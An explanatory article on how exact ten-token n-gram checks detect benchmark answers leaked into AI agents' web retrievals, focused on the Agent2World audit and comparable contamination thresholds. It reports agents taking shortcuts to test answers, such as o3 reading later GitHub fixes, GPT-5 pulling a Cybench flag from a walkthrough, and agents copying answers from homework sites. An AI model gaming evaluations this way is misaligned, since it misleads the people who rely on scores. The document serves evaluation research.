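# Exact n-gram checks for leaked answers in AI agents' web searches, and what they miss

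## How can an agent come across the answers to its own test?

An evaluator can use an exact n-gram check to find out whether an AI system retrieved a test's answers while taking the test with web access. The evaluator compares the text that the system's searches returned with the official answer, looking for a run of consecutive words, ten for example, that appears in both. A shared run suggests that a page the system read contained all or part of the answer. Developers, users and independent evaluators rely on test scores to track what AI systems can do and to decide how to use them, as Hamin and Edelman note in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But a system that looked up the answer can earn the same score as one that worked it out.

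### Benchmarks, reference solutions and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks resemble exams, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions from more than a hundred fields. Others test practical work. In SWE-bench Verified, a system must fix real past bugs in open-source software. Cybench consists of challenges from hacking competitions, in which the system must break into or take apart a program to extract a secret string called the "flag".

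Each task has a reference solution, also called the "gold answer", which is the benchmark's own correct answer. It may be the letter of a multiple-choice option, a person's name, a flag, a few changed lines of code or an entire program. Benchmarks do not always score an agent's answer by comparing it directly with the reference solution. SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as correct if the software then passes a set of automatic tests, so an agent can succeed with code that looks nothing like the reference solution.

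An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as web search or a command line. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual cycle in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. The model reasons over everything it has seen so far, chooses a next step and acts, for instance by sending a query to a search engine. The result, called an observation, is added to the text the model reasons over in the next round, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Web search involves two operations. A search returns a ranked list of web addresses with short snippets of text, and a visit opens one of those pages so that the agent can extract or summarise what it needs.

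To answer one question from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, an agent must identify the Hells Angels member who stabbed a man at an unnamed 1969 rock concert. The benchmark's designers intended the agent to work out which concert it was, then search for accounts of the killing, then find the name. Each search and page visit adds text to the agent's working material, and nothing in this process separates pages about the concert from pages about the benchmark.

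The retrieval log is the stored record of the text that these searches and visits returned. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system whose agents write programs that simulate an environment. In that study, the log for each task holds the snippets and the page text from every address the research agent visited. According to Wang and colleagues, commercial research agents give outsiders a finished summary and a list of addresses, but not the searches and intermediate text that led to them.

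### How answers reach the web

An agent can find the answers most directly on the sites where researchers publish their datasets. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts many benchmarks complete with answers. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam and of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, restricted access to their datasets there, but anyone who obtains access can upload an unrestricted copy. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, traced the leaks they observed to such third-party copies. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a distinctive marker that benchmark makers insert so that AI developers can recognise the data and exclude it from training. In one run, an agent found a copy of Humanity's Last Exam and discarded its own answer after comparing it with the listed one.

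Code repositories such as GitHub hold copies of benchmarks too, and for programming tasks they also hold the original fixes. The software's maintainers fixed the bugs in SWE-bench Verified before the benchmark existed, so anyone can read the fixes in a newer version of the software without a leaked copy of the benchmark. CAISI found in its evaluation logs that OpenAI's model o3 had done this by fetching the latest code from GitHub, or by installing the newest release of the package and reading the source. The evaluators had left internet access on because agents needed it to install the software their tasks depended on.

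Answers to Cybench tasks can also be found online, because competitors and organisers often post walkthroughs after a hacking competition, and some include the flag. In one CAISI transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough from the command line, searched it for the three letters that begin flags of that type, and submitted the string it found. It did this without a dedicated search tool, so a retrieval log that covered only such a tool would not have included the page.

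Medical benchmarks leak through study aids. Their questions often come from licensing and entrance exams, which students and companies copy onto exam-preparation sites, question banks and forums. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent is reasoning through a clinical question when it opens a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that lists the correct option. The agent then drops its own reasoning and adopts the listed answer.

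Research papers are a less obvious source of answers. They often illustrate their work with sample questions, usually printed with the answers. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) found the Hells Angels question printed word for word, with its answer, in a paper that an ordinary web search returns. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents across nine benchmarks, found eight cases in which agents working on web-research tasks came across a gold answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper on the preprint server arXiv.

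An agent can also find the source material for the benchmark's tasks. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, consists of questions about particular Wikipedia passages, and Dammu observed that a search for the question alone often returns the original passage near the top of the results. Restricting the agent to reputable sources does not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues tested a commercial agent, Valyu, that seemed to draw on curated collections such as PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. They found no leaks on 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark, but most questions leaked on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts.

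Dammu tallied the web domains that exposed five question-answering benchmarks. For SQuAD, the largest contributor was the benchmark's own project site, followed by Wikipedia. For HotpotQA, it was Hugging Face. Quora, Reddit, a homework site, Scribd and the film database IMDb appear further down the tally. Research on leaks can also cause more of them. Han and colleagues warn that published agent logs spread benchmark data beyond its original source, but they published their own complete logs so that others could audit the results.

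Some leaked answers reach an agent without coming from the web, so they don't appear in a log of web retrievals. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left accessible to them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had to discard one ready-made agent because its instructions included actual test examples.

### Training-time and search-time contamination

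Researchers worried about leaked tests well before agents could search. For much of the history of machine learning, they guarded against leaks by training a system on one part of the data and testing it on another. As Dammu recounts, this worked because a model started from random values and learned the task from data that the benchmark's designers had chosen. Developers now train language models on enormous collections of web text, and benchmarks are also published on the web. When a model's training data includes test material, which is called training-time contamination, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites a sign of this in GPT-4. When researchers removed an answer option from questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, the model could supply the exact missing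 option 57% of the time.

One common defence is to use questions newer than the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, so that the model cannot have memorised them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes this approach as turning evaluation into a moving target. LiveBench, for example, releases new questions every month and draws them from recent papers, news articles and datasets.

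A search tool removes that protection. Han and colleagues named the problem search-time contamination, which they said occurs when the material an agent retrieves during an evaluation contains clues to a question's answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". Copies of the dataset and papers that quote it fit this definition. Read strictly, though, the definition excludes the GitHub repairs and the competition walkthroughs, which existed before the benchmark and were not derived from it.

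CAISI uses a broader term, solution contamination, for any case in which an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluators intended and what the real situation would offer. o3's shortcut counts because a programmer facing a new fault cannot look up a repair that doesn't exist yet. Wikipedia passages are harder to classify because finding the source passage is a shortcut if a benchmark is supposed to measure reasoning, but is the task itself if it is supposed to measure search. For an audit of retrieval logs, the most workable definition of search-time contamination is test material that an agent retrieves while taking the test, regardless of who put it online or when.

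Training-time and search-time contamination can occur independently. CAISI points out that an agent can retrieve a solution even when the benchmark is newer than the model and so could not have leaked into its training data. Wang and colleagues saw leaks on both old and recent benchmarks, through papers, data hosts and forum discussions. Benchmarks built from recent news are also vulnerable because the agent can find that news online.

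An agent may also retrieve only pages without leaked answers, or no pages at all, and still answer from memory. A clean retrieval log therefore doesn't show whether the model memorised the answers. Dammu looked for benchmark questions in a large public collection of web text, as a stand-in for training data, and separately in live search results. He found 3.9% of SQuAD questions in the web collection and 11.0% in the search results. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the figures were 11.5% and 5.4%. These figures are rough because the web collection is not the actual training data of any particular model, but anyone who had checked only one source would have ranked the two benchmarks in the wrong order for the other.

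### Tokens, n-grams and the case for comparing text

To compare two texts mechanically, a program first cuts them into tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, or simply whatever stands between two spaces. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Cut at the spaces, the sentence "The agent opened the second search result" has seven tokens and yields five 3-grams:

- The agent opened
- agent opened the
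- opened the second
- the second search
- second search result

The runs overlap because each one starts one token after the previous one. A text of m tokens contains m − n + 1 n-grams if m ≥ n. Two texts have an exact n-gram overlap if they share at least one n-gram, token for token. The longest n-gram that "Nobody opened the second envelope" shares with the sentence above is "opened the second", so the two overlap at n = 3 but not at any larger n.

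An evaluator who has the retrieval log and the reference solution can start by comparing the two texts. This does not require access to the model's inner workings, and the evaluator can do it months after the test. Nor does the evaluator need to guess which of the many possible sources leaked the answer, because the comparison treats a blog post, a forum reply and an official dataset page alike. Han and colleagues used a simpler check that flagged only web addresses containing both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, and they acknowledge that it could not detect leaks from anywhere else.

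Wang and colleagues found that pages containing the answer to a test question reliably helped the agent, while pages that only repeated the question did not. *Agent2World* therefore compared its logs with the reference programs rather than the questions, and found no shared run of ten tokens in any of 151 test instances.

Dammu gives two practical arguments for literal matching over methods that try to recognise paraphrase. First, every flagged case comes with the matching passage, so a person can open the source and judge whether it is a leak or a coincidence. Second, a computer can look up exact strings in an index, so searching remains practical even across billions of documents. Paraphrase detectors can catch more, but their results depend on the choice of model and threshold, and they work poorly when comparing a short question with a long web page.

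## How does the exact ten-token check work?

*Agent2World*, the paper that found no shared run of ten tokens, describes a team of language-model agents that turn a written description of an environment into a program that simulates it. Such a program, called a symbolic world model, tracks the state of a small world, such as a robot arm and the object it pushes, and computes how each action changes that state. Planning software can then try out a sequence of actions in the program before anyone carries it out. The agents write some of these models in Python and others in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that defines each action by its preconditions and effects.

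### The search agent and its effect on scores

Written descriptions of an environment leave gaps, which an agent called the Deep Researcher tries to fill. It lists the open questions, then in each round picks one, searches the web, opens pages and summarises what it found. It gives a structured report to another agent, the Model Developer, which writes a program that simulates the environment and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated space for running code. Two testing agents then look for faults, one by writing automatic tests and the other by playing through the simulation, and the Model Developer revises the program in response.

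Pusher-v4, for example, is a simulated arm with seven joints that pushes an object towards a target. The Deep Researcher's report on it includes the length of a time step (0.05 seconds), the limit of 100 steps, the area in which the object may start and the weights of the three reward terms. A program with any of these values wrong would behave differently from the original environment.

The researchers measured what searching adds by removing the Deep Researcher and running the rest of the system again on the Code World Models Benchmark. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) introduced this benchmark, which scores a program partly by how well a planner performs using that program. On this measure, 0 is the result of acting at random and 1 is the same planner's result with the true environment. Without the Deep Researcher, the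 score fell from 0.83 to 0.44 on tasks with discrete actions, where the planner chooses from a fixed set such as left or right. It fell from 0.31 to 0.22 on tasks with continuous actions, such as how much torque to apply to a joint.

The programs' single-step predictions got only slightly worse, with accuracy on the discrete tasks falling from 0.92 to 0.88. Dainese and colleagues had already seen planners do badly with mostly accurate programs. They attributed this largely to wrong predictions of when an episode ends, which happens rarely but strongly affects planning.

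The drop of 0.39 is based on few environments. The averages in *Agent2World* imply that only six of the benchmark's 18 environments have discrete actions, so two or three of them could account for much of the drop. Searching also helped less in a different system. When the researchers added the Deep Researcher to GIF-MCTS, an older method for writing such programs, the discrete score rose from 0.68 to 0.80 and the continuous score fell from 0.18 to 0.15. They ran neither comparison on the other two benchmarks. Even so, part of the system's score comes from web searches, so it matters what those searches found.

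### Public sources and the denylist

The reference solutions for all three benchmarks are public or come from public material. Dainese and colleagues adapted their 18 environments from Gymnasium, an openly available Python library of simulated environments. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2023) wrote the 32 small text games in *ByteSized32* in Python and put the code on GitHub. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Text2World* by gathering 1,801 PDDL files from public repositories and planning competitions and narrowing them down to 103 environments.

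Before they ran the tests, the *Agent2World* researchers set up a denylist, a list of sites that the search tool may not return or open, to keep solutions from leaking out of source repositories and discussion pages. Their examples of blocked sites are the Hugging Face pages of Text2World and ByteSized32, the source code of the Code World Models Benchmark, and the code repository of OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. The examples do not include the GitHub copy of ByteSized32 or the archives of the planning competitions, though the full list may include them.

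As a second barrier, the Deep Researcher's instructions prohibited it from accessing, copying, quoting or deriving anything from the raw source code of Gym, Gymnasium or similar repositories. However, if a repository was the only evidence available, the agent could describe the code's behaviour without copying it and mark the description as an inference.

Text from a blocked site cannot enter the retrieval log, so the overlap check tested only what the denylist let through. Unlike a denylist, an instruction works only if the agent follows it. The Deep Researcher's report on CliffWalking, a simple grid game, led to a specification with the note "No source code copied". An evaluator can test such a note against the retrieval log without having to trust the agent.

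### The procedure step by step

The check uses two texts for each task and produces a yes or a no.

1. Take the reference solution, G. Join all the text that the Deep Researcher retrieved for the same task, both page bodies and search snippets, into one long text, L.
2. Split G and L into tokens at whitespace, meaning spaces, tabs and line breaks.
3. Collect every run of ten consecutive tokens in G, and do the same for L.
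4. Mark the task as contaminated if at least one run appears in both collections.

In symbols, let a text X consist of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₘ. Its set of ten-token runs is

S(X) = { (xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁, …, xᵢ₊₉) : 1 ≤ i ≤ m − 9 }

and the task counts as contaminated exactly when

S(G) ∩ S(L) ≠ ∅.

A text with fewer than ten tokens contains no ten-token runs, so it cannot produce a match. This limit does not matter here because the reference solutions are whole programs. The games in ByteSized32, for example, average 618 lines of code.

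The procedure fits into a few lines of Python:

```python
def contaminated(reference, pages, n=10):
    g = reference.split()
    log = " ".join(pages).split()

    runs = set()
    for i in range(len(g) - n + 1):
        runs.add(tuple(g[i:i+n]))

    for i in range(len(log) - n + 1):
        if tuple(log[i:i+n]) in runs:
            return True
    return False
```

This version stores only the ten-token runs from the reference solution and moves through the log one token at a time. It stops at the first match, since further matches would not change the result. To inspect the matches, an evaluator would let it continue and record the position of each one.

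### An invented match

Suppose a benchmark asks for a PDDL model of a robot that waters plants, and the reference solution contains these two lines:

```
:precondition (and (at ?r ?p) (has-water ?r) (dry ?p))
:effect (and (not (dry ?p)) (watered ?p))
```

The robot `?r` can water the plant `?p` if the robot is at the plant and has water, and the plant is dry. Afterwards the plant is no longer dry and counts as watered. Splitting the passage at whitespace leaves the brackets attached to the neighbouring words, so the first few tokens are `:precondition`, `(and`, `(at`, `?r` and `?p)`. The passage has 16 tokens and therefore seven overlapping runs of ten tokens.

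Now suppose the agent opened a forum page with this reply:

```
Try this: :precondition (and (at ?r ?p)
   (has-water ?r) (dry ?p)) :effect (watered ?p)
```

The reply has 14 tokens, which form five overlapping runs of ten. The third run, from `:precondition` to `:effect`, is identical to the first run in the reference solution. No other run matches, because the reference continues with `(and` where the reply continues with `(watered`. One match is enough, so the task counts as contaminated. Differences in line breaks and indentation don't affect the result, because splitting at whitespace discards them.

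One extra space can prevent the match. If the reply's author had typed `(dry ?p) )` with a space before the last bracket, the token `?p))` would have become two tokens, `?p)` and `)`. The longest shared run would then be eight tokens, so the check would return "not contaminated". PDDL software ignores that space, so the two versions mean the same thing.

### What the check costs to run

Comparing every ten-token run in one text with every run in the other would be wasteful. A reference solution of 5,000 tokens has 4,991 runs and a log of 20,000 tokens has 19,991, which makes nearly 100 million pairs.

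Python's sets avoid this by hashing. A hash function converts each run into a number, which determines where the program stores the run in a table. To check whether a run from the log is in the reference solution, the program computes the run's number and looks in that one place. A lookup takes about the same time on average however many runs the table holds. The example then needs 4,991 insertions and at most 19,991 lookups, or about 25,000 operations. Doubling the length of both texts doubles the work, whereas pairwise comparison would take four times as long.

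Different runs can occasionally receive the same number. The code above still gives the right answer, because Python compares the runs themselves before it reports a match.

An ordinary laptop can check all the texts in this case in seconds, because they are short. According to *Agent2World*, the Deep Researcher's language model took in about 21,000 tokens per task on Text2World and ByteSized32 and 29,000 on the Code World Models Benchmark. That adds up to about 3.3 million tokens over all the tasks. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the logs, because they include the agent's instructions, and language models break text into smaller tokens than splitting on whitespace does.

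### Results on three benchmarks

The 151 tasks came from three benchmarks of very different sizes.

| Benchmark | Reference solutions | Tasks checked | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteSized32 | Python text games | 32 | 0 |
| Code World Models Benchmark | Python environments | 18 | 0 |
| Text2World | PDDL models | 101 | 0 |

The researchers included only tasks on which the Deep Researcher ran at least once, but the counts equal the full size of each benchmark, so the agent must have run on every task. Text2World contributes 101 tasks because Hu and colleagues set aside two of its 103 environments as worked examples. Wang, Todd and colleagues wrote the 32 games in ByteSized32 as examples for a model to imitate and tested it on 16 other task descriptions, but *Agent2World* uses the games themselves as the benchmark.

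The researchers ran the check to address the concern that the Deep Researcher "may accidentally retrieve or copy target solutions from the internet". They argue that in code and PDDL, an exact ten-token overlap is a strong sign that someone has nearly copied a particular implementation, because common programming idioms would not produce one. They took the ten-token length from earlier work on the training data of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They found no such overlap, and infer that the Deep Researcher is not directly copying solutions from the web and that the performance gains are "unlikely to be due to egregious test-set leakage".

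This conclusion does not rule out every leak. "Egregious" limits it to blatant cases, and "directly copying" excludes an agent that reads a solution and restates it. How much we can conclude from the zeros depends on which leaks the procedure would have caught, which depends on several of the researchers' design choices.

### Choices inside the procedure

Splitting at whitespace is simple and easy to reproduce. Indentation and line breaks don't affect the result, but other spacing does. The Python statement `x=x+v*dt` is one token and `x = x + v * dt` is seven, although both do the same thing. Ten tokens can therefore cover two lines of loosely spaced code or a much longer stretch of compact code. A tokenizer built for the programming language would separate names, operators and brackets, so it would produce the same tokens for both versions.

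The researchers do not mention filtering out common elements of PDDL. In the invented match, three of the ten tokens are PDDL keywords and four are variables, which leaves only `(at`, `(has-water` and `(dry` to identify the robot and its plants. Hu and colleagues, a team with the same lead researcher, had excluded keywords and variables when they tested whether GPT-4 had memorised their PDDL files. They gave the model the first 20 tokens of each file, had it write the rest, and compared the results using runs of ten tokens with up to four mismatches. They found a contamination rate of 0.04 for Text2World, compared with 0.47 for the collections in earlier studies.

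In the watering example, allowing four mismatches would catch the passage with the extra space, which differs from the reference in two of ten positions. Excluding keywords and variables would prevent a match made up mostly of standard PDDL. The exact check in *Agent2World* allows no mismatches and counts keywords and variables. It found no matches, so counting those tokens caused no false positives, but requiring exact matches may have caused it to miss leaked text.

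Comments can also count towards a match, unless the evaluator removes them first. The games in ByteSized32 contain almost 200 lines of comments on average, including a description of the task and an outline of its solution. Such text is unlikely to appear on an unrelated page, so it helps identify a verbatim copy of the file. If someone republished the code without the comments, the code itself could still match.

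The check flags a task if it finds even one shared ten-token run, so a page with only ten matching tokens gets the same label as a page containing the whole program. All 32 games in ByteSized32 build on the same basic classes for objects, containers and devices, so a page with the code for the dishwasher game would probably also match the reference solution for the campfire game. The match would correctly show that benchmark code had reached the agent, but the evaluator would have to read it to learn whether it gave away the answer to the campfire task.

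*AgriGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that give farming advice, uses a looser comparison. Its audit also joins the text retrieved for each test case, but it removes common words such as "the" and then measures how much vocabulary the retrieved text shares with a hidden expert answer. This suits written advice, because two experts would rarely use the same ten words in a row. But retrieved text on the same subject as the answer shares vocabulary with it whether or not it gives the answer away. *AgriGym* therefore treats the measure as a proxy for leakage, and notes that species names naturally recur across agricultural sources.

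Joining all the pages into one text simplifies the bookkeeping, but the result does not show which page matched. In principle, the last words of one page and the first words of the next could also form a run that neither page contains. An evaluator can avoid both problems by checking each page separately and keeping its address. The researchers describe the log as covering "page bodies and snippets from all visited URLs", which leaves unclear whether it includes snippets from search results that the agent never opened. The log covers only the Deep Researcher. The Model Developer and one of the testing agents could run code, and if their sandbox had internet access, anything they downloaded would be missing from the log.

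The check compares the reference solution with the retrieved text, not with the program that the agents wrote. It therefore tests whether the Deep Researcher retrieved the answer, not whether the system used it. To test that, an evaluator would also have to compare the retrieved text with the finished program. Comparing only the finished program with the reference solution would not be enough, because a model can reproduce code from its training data. Dainese and colleagues noticed that parts of their generated programs resembled implementations available online, including the values of constants in CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, although their method involved no web search.

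For Text2World, the researchers compared finished programs with reference solutions to measure quality. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and converted the count into a percentage of similarity. The full system, with web search and testing, scored 81.0%. The same language model scored 82.8% when it wrote the PDDL in a single attempt without any tools. Widespread copying of reference solutions should have pushed the full system's score well above the single-attempt score. But both scores are averages over 101 tasks, so a handful of copied programs would barely change them.

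## Why ten tokens, and what changes with another length?

*Agent2World* explains the choice of ten tokens in one sentence, calling the length "relatively long" and citing common practice in contamination analyses for Llama 2. Any such check needs a minimum length because unrelated texts share short runs such as "one of the". A higher minimum reduces accidental matches but misses more edited copies. The researchers who set the usual lengths were balancing these two errors for training data, which can be a hundred million times larger than the retrieval log for one task.

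### How researchers arrived at ten

The best-known length is 13 words, from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Before training, the GPT-3 team searched the training data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test set, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. They deleted each matching run and a window of 200 characters around it. At first they had deleted the whole document, but this could remove an entire book because a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted a single line from it.

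The team also measured how much each test set overlapped with the training data, using an n that varied by test set. They set n to the 5th percentile of the test set's example lengths in words, with a maximum of 13. The minimum was 8, except on artificial tasks such as unscrambling words, because lower values produced spurious matches. They set the maximum "for performance reasons", which presumably means to limit computing time, not because they had found that 13 words separate copying from coincidence. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, n was ten.

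Google's researchers used runs of only eight words for their PaLM model, but required many of them to match. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of that name, says Google counted a test item as contaminated if 70% of its 8-grams occurred somewhere in the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) records that Meta's own minimum was ten tokens for Llama 2 and eight for Llama 3. The developers of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, two families of programming models, also used ten. They removed training text that shared even one 10-gram with coding tests such as HumanEval. Their method is closer to the rule in *Agent2World* than Llama 2's is.

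Some researchers count characters instead. OpenAI looked for 50 matching characters when it checked GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). In *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues used the same length to search an index of 46 terabytes of web text. They cut each test question into 50-character windows, starting a new window at each word, and called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its windows appeared in the collection they searched.

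*Latxa* (2024), a paper on a language model for Basque, uses no fixed length because test items vary so much in size. Instead, it looks for the longest run that each item shares with the training data. The median question in one of its benchmarks had four words, so an eight-word minimum would have missed most of the questions.

| Check | Unit | Minimum run | What counts as contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
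| GPT-3 | Words, without capitals or punctuation | 8 to 13 for most test sets | One shared run |
| PaLM | Words | 8 | 70% of the item's runs |
| *Llama 2* | Pieces of words | 10 | Graded by share of tokens matched, with cut-offs at 20% and 80% |
| Xu and colleagues | Characters | 50 | 80% of the item's windows |
| *Agent2World* | Strings between spaces | 10 | One shared run |

The match threshold in the last column can matter more than the length. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied several of these rules to the same training data, using a benchmark of news articles. They flagged 1.32% of the training documents when one shared 10-gram was enough, but 0.03% when 70% of the 8-grams in a sentence had to match, as in PaLM's rule. The second rule flagged about 44 times fewer documents even though it used shorter n-grams.

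### What ten tokens meant for Llama 2

The Llama 2 team scored each test item by the percentage of its tokens that were contaminated. They counted a token as contaminated if it lay inside a run of more than ten tokens that occurred in both the test item and the training data, though elsewhere their report implies a minimum of exactly ten. They called items below 20% "clean" and items at 80% or above "dirty", and compared how well the model did on each group.

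Suppose a reference solution has 300 tokens and a retrieved page shares one run of 12 tokens with it. The rule in *Agent2World* flags the task. Under Llama 2's scoring, 4% of the solution is contaminated, so it counts as clean. It would stop counting as clean at 60 matching tokens (20%) and start counting as dirty at 240 (80%).

Ten was also the lowest setting the team tried. A test item can collect many marked tokens from fragments scattered across unrelated documents, which are unlikely to help a model. The team therefore repeated the analysis with minimum lengths of 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, and reported the longest at which contamination still appeared to raise scores. This was 40 tokens for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, and 50 for the humanities questions in MMLU. On those questions, at the 50-token minimum, the largest Llama 2 model scored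 62.2 on clean items and 85.8 on dirty ones. *Agent2World* adopted the ten-token minimum but not the scoring that went with it.

Llama 2's method also allowed up to four mismatched tokens to account for formatting differences. But the team did not allow a mismatch in the first ten tokens, so the tolerance could only extend a match that already began with ten identical tokens. Llama 2's check would therefore also have missed an edited copy with no run of ten identical tokens.

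The tolerance seems to make little difference in practice. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) ranked the items in 13 benchmarks by contamination, first allowing no mismatches and then allowing five. The two rankings were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.978. The researchers suspect this is because the method accepts only substitutions. An inserted or deleted token moves all the later tokens out of line and ends the match, as the extra space does in the watering example.

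### How much text ten tokens cover

The following line of Python could end an episode in a pole-balancing simulation:

```python
if abs(x) > x_limit or abs(theta) > theta_limit or done:
```

The code has exactly ten tokens when split at whitespace. A Python tokenizer would produce 17. Llama 2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces and breaks up any string not in it. It would probably split `x_limit` and `theta_limit` too, producing around 20 tokens in total. The first ten would reach only about as far as the first `or`.

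The difference is larger for numbers, because Llama 2's tokenizer splits them into single digits. CartPole ends an episode when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, or 0.20943951 radians. Splitting at whitespace leaves that number as one token, while Llama 2's tokenizer turns it into ten tokens (nine digits and a decimal point). Any two texts that give this angle to eight decimal places would therefore share ten Llama 2 tokens in a row.

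Ten whitespace tokens of code can cover about twice as much text as ten of Llama 2's tokens. The check in *Agent2World* therefore requires a longer match than Llama 2's check, although both use ten tokens. The longer match makes accidental matches rarer, but it also causes the check to miss more copies.

GPT-3's word-based rule would suit code less well because it ignores punctuation. A change in punctuation rarely means that an English sentence came from a different source, but it often changes what a program does. If the rule treats arithmetic signs as punctuation, `a + b` and `a - b` become the same two words. In ordinary prose, ten words and their spaces are roughly 55 to 60 characters long, so a ten-word minimum and a 50-character minimum require similar amounts of text.

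### Accidental matches

A simple calculation gives the number of matches to expect from chance alone. Let |G| be the number of tokens in the reference solution and |L| the number in the log. Let c be the probability that a token picked at random from one text is the same as a token picked at random from the other. There are (|G| − n + 1)(|L| − n + 1) ways to pair a run from the solution with a run from the log. If each token were independent of its neighbours, all n positions in a pair would agree with probability cⁿ. The expected number of accidental matches is then about

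(|G| − n + 1)(|L| − n + 1) cⁿ.

Frequent symbols account for much of c. If `=` makes up a fifth of the tokens in both texts, it contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to c. With c = 0.05, a reference solution of 300 tokens and a log of 20,000, the formula gives about 1.85 accidental matches per task at n = 5, so nearly every task would need a further check. The expected number falls to about 0.0002 at n = 8 and less than 0.000001 at n = 10.

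If all 151 tasks in *Agent2World* had texts of this size, the formula would give about 0.7 accidental matches in total at n = 7, and 0.03 at n = 8. Eight tokens, the GPT-3 team's usual minimum, would have been enough by this measure. But the result depends heavily on c. If the language were so repetitive that c reached 0.2, even a ten-token check would produce about 0.6 accidental matches per task.

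The formula's main weakness is that it assumes tokens are independent. In real text, the first few words of a phrase often determine the rest. With c = 0.05, each additional token should remove 95% of accidental matches. But when Jiang and colleagues raised n from 9 to 10 and then to 11 on the news benchmark, the share of flagged training documents fell from 3.48% to 1.32% to 0.54%, a drop of only about 60% per token. Some of the remaining documents may have been real copies, but stock phrases would produce the same slow decline.

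The GPT-3 team found many such phrases even at 13 words. They inspected the runs that matched more than ten training documents, found that most were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate or similar text, and ignored them. Software also contains boilerplate, such as the widely used MIT licence. Its first ten tokens are "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person", and it continues for more than a hundred words, so no practical minimum length would exclude it.

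Programs that use the Gymnasium library often start with lines like these:

```python
import numpy as np
import gymnasium as gym
from gymnasium import spaces
```

The three lines form one run of 12 tokens. If a reference solution and a tutorial both contained them, the check would flag the task even if the tutorial dealt with an entirely different environment. PDDL has similar formulas. Two unrelated planning models could both include this opening of an action:

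```
:parameters (?x - object ?y - object)
:precondition (and
```

This has nine tokens, so a check with n = 8 would report a match and one with n = 10 would not. If the action took a third object, the run would grow to 12 tokens and the n = 10 check would report a match too. Such formulas are exceptions to *Agent2World*'s argument that common idioms would not produce a ten-token match, though none caused a match in that study.

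Requiring a large share of an item to match handles stock phrases better than requiring a longer matching run. When Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions they had labelled dirty, only 1% to 3.1% were false alarms, depending on the text collection. These were very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a page of unrelated sentences. Requiring a large share to match would suit an audit for whole copied programs, but it would miss a page that contained only the decisive ten lines of a long program.

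### Copies that the check misses

Now suppose that a page contains a copy of the reference solution that someone has edited. Let m be the number of tokens in the solution, and let q be the probability that any one token survives the editing, independently of the others. A particular run of n tokens survives intact with probability qⁿ. Surviving runs overlap, so to avoid counting the same stretch repeatedly, count only the places where an unbroken stretch begins. A stretch can begin at the first token, or at a later token if the one before it was changed, which happens with probability 1 − q. The expected number of unbroken stretches of at least n tokens is therefore

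[(m − n)(1 − q) + 1] qⁿ

and the probability that at least one exists is approximately

1 − exp(−[(m − n)(1 − q) + 1] qⁿ).

The table gives this probability for a solution of 300 tokens, next to the expected number of accidental matches from the earlier formula.

| n | Accidental matches per task | Copy detected, 80% of tokens survive | Copy detected, 60% survive | Copy detected, 50% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
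| 5 | 1.85 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.0002 | over 99.9% | 86% | 44% |
| 10 | under 0.000001 | 99.8% | 51% | 13% |
| 13 | under 0.000000001 | 96% | 14% | 2% |
| 20 | practically none | 48% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Match lengths of 8, 10 and 13 tokens all work well if a fifth of the tokens have changed. If two fifths have changed, using ten tokens instead of eight lowers the chance of detection from 86% to 51%. It also removes accidental matches, but these were already rare.

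People do not edit at random, however, and the position of the changes can matter more than their number. If someone rewrites the first 180 tokens of the solution and leaves the remaining 120 alone, 60% of it has changed, but a check using any length in the table would still catch the copy. Changing every tenth token alters only 10% of the solution but leaves no unchanged run longer than nine tokens, so the check in *Agent2World* would find nothing. Systematic renaming is closer to the second pattern, because a variable's name can recur on almost every line. The percentages in the table are therefore useful for comparing lengths, but they do not estimate how many real leaks a check would catch.

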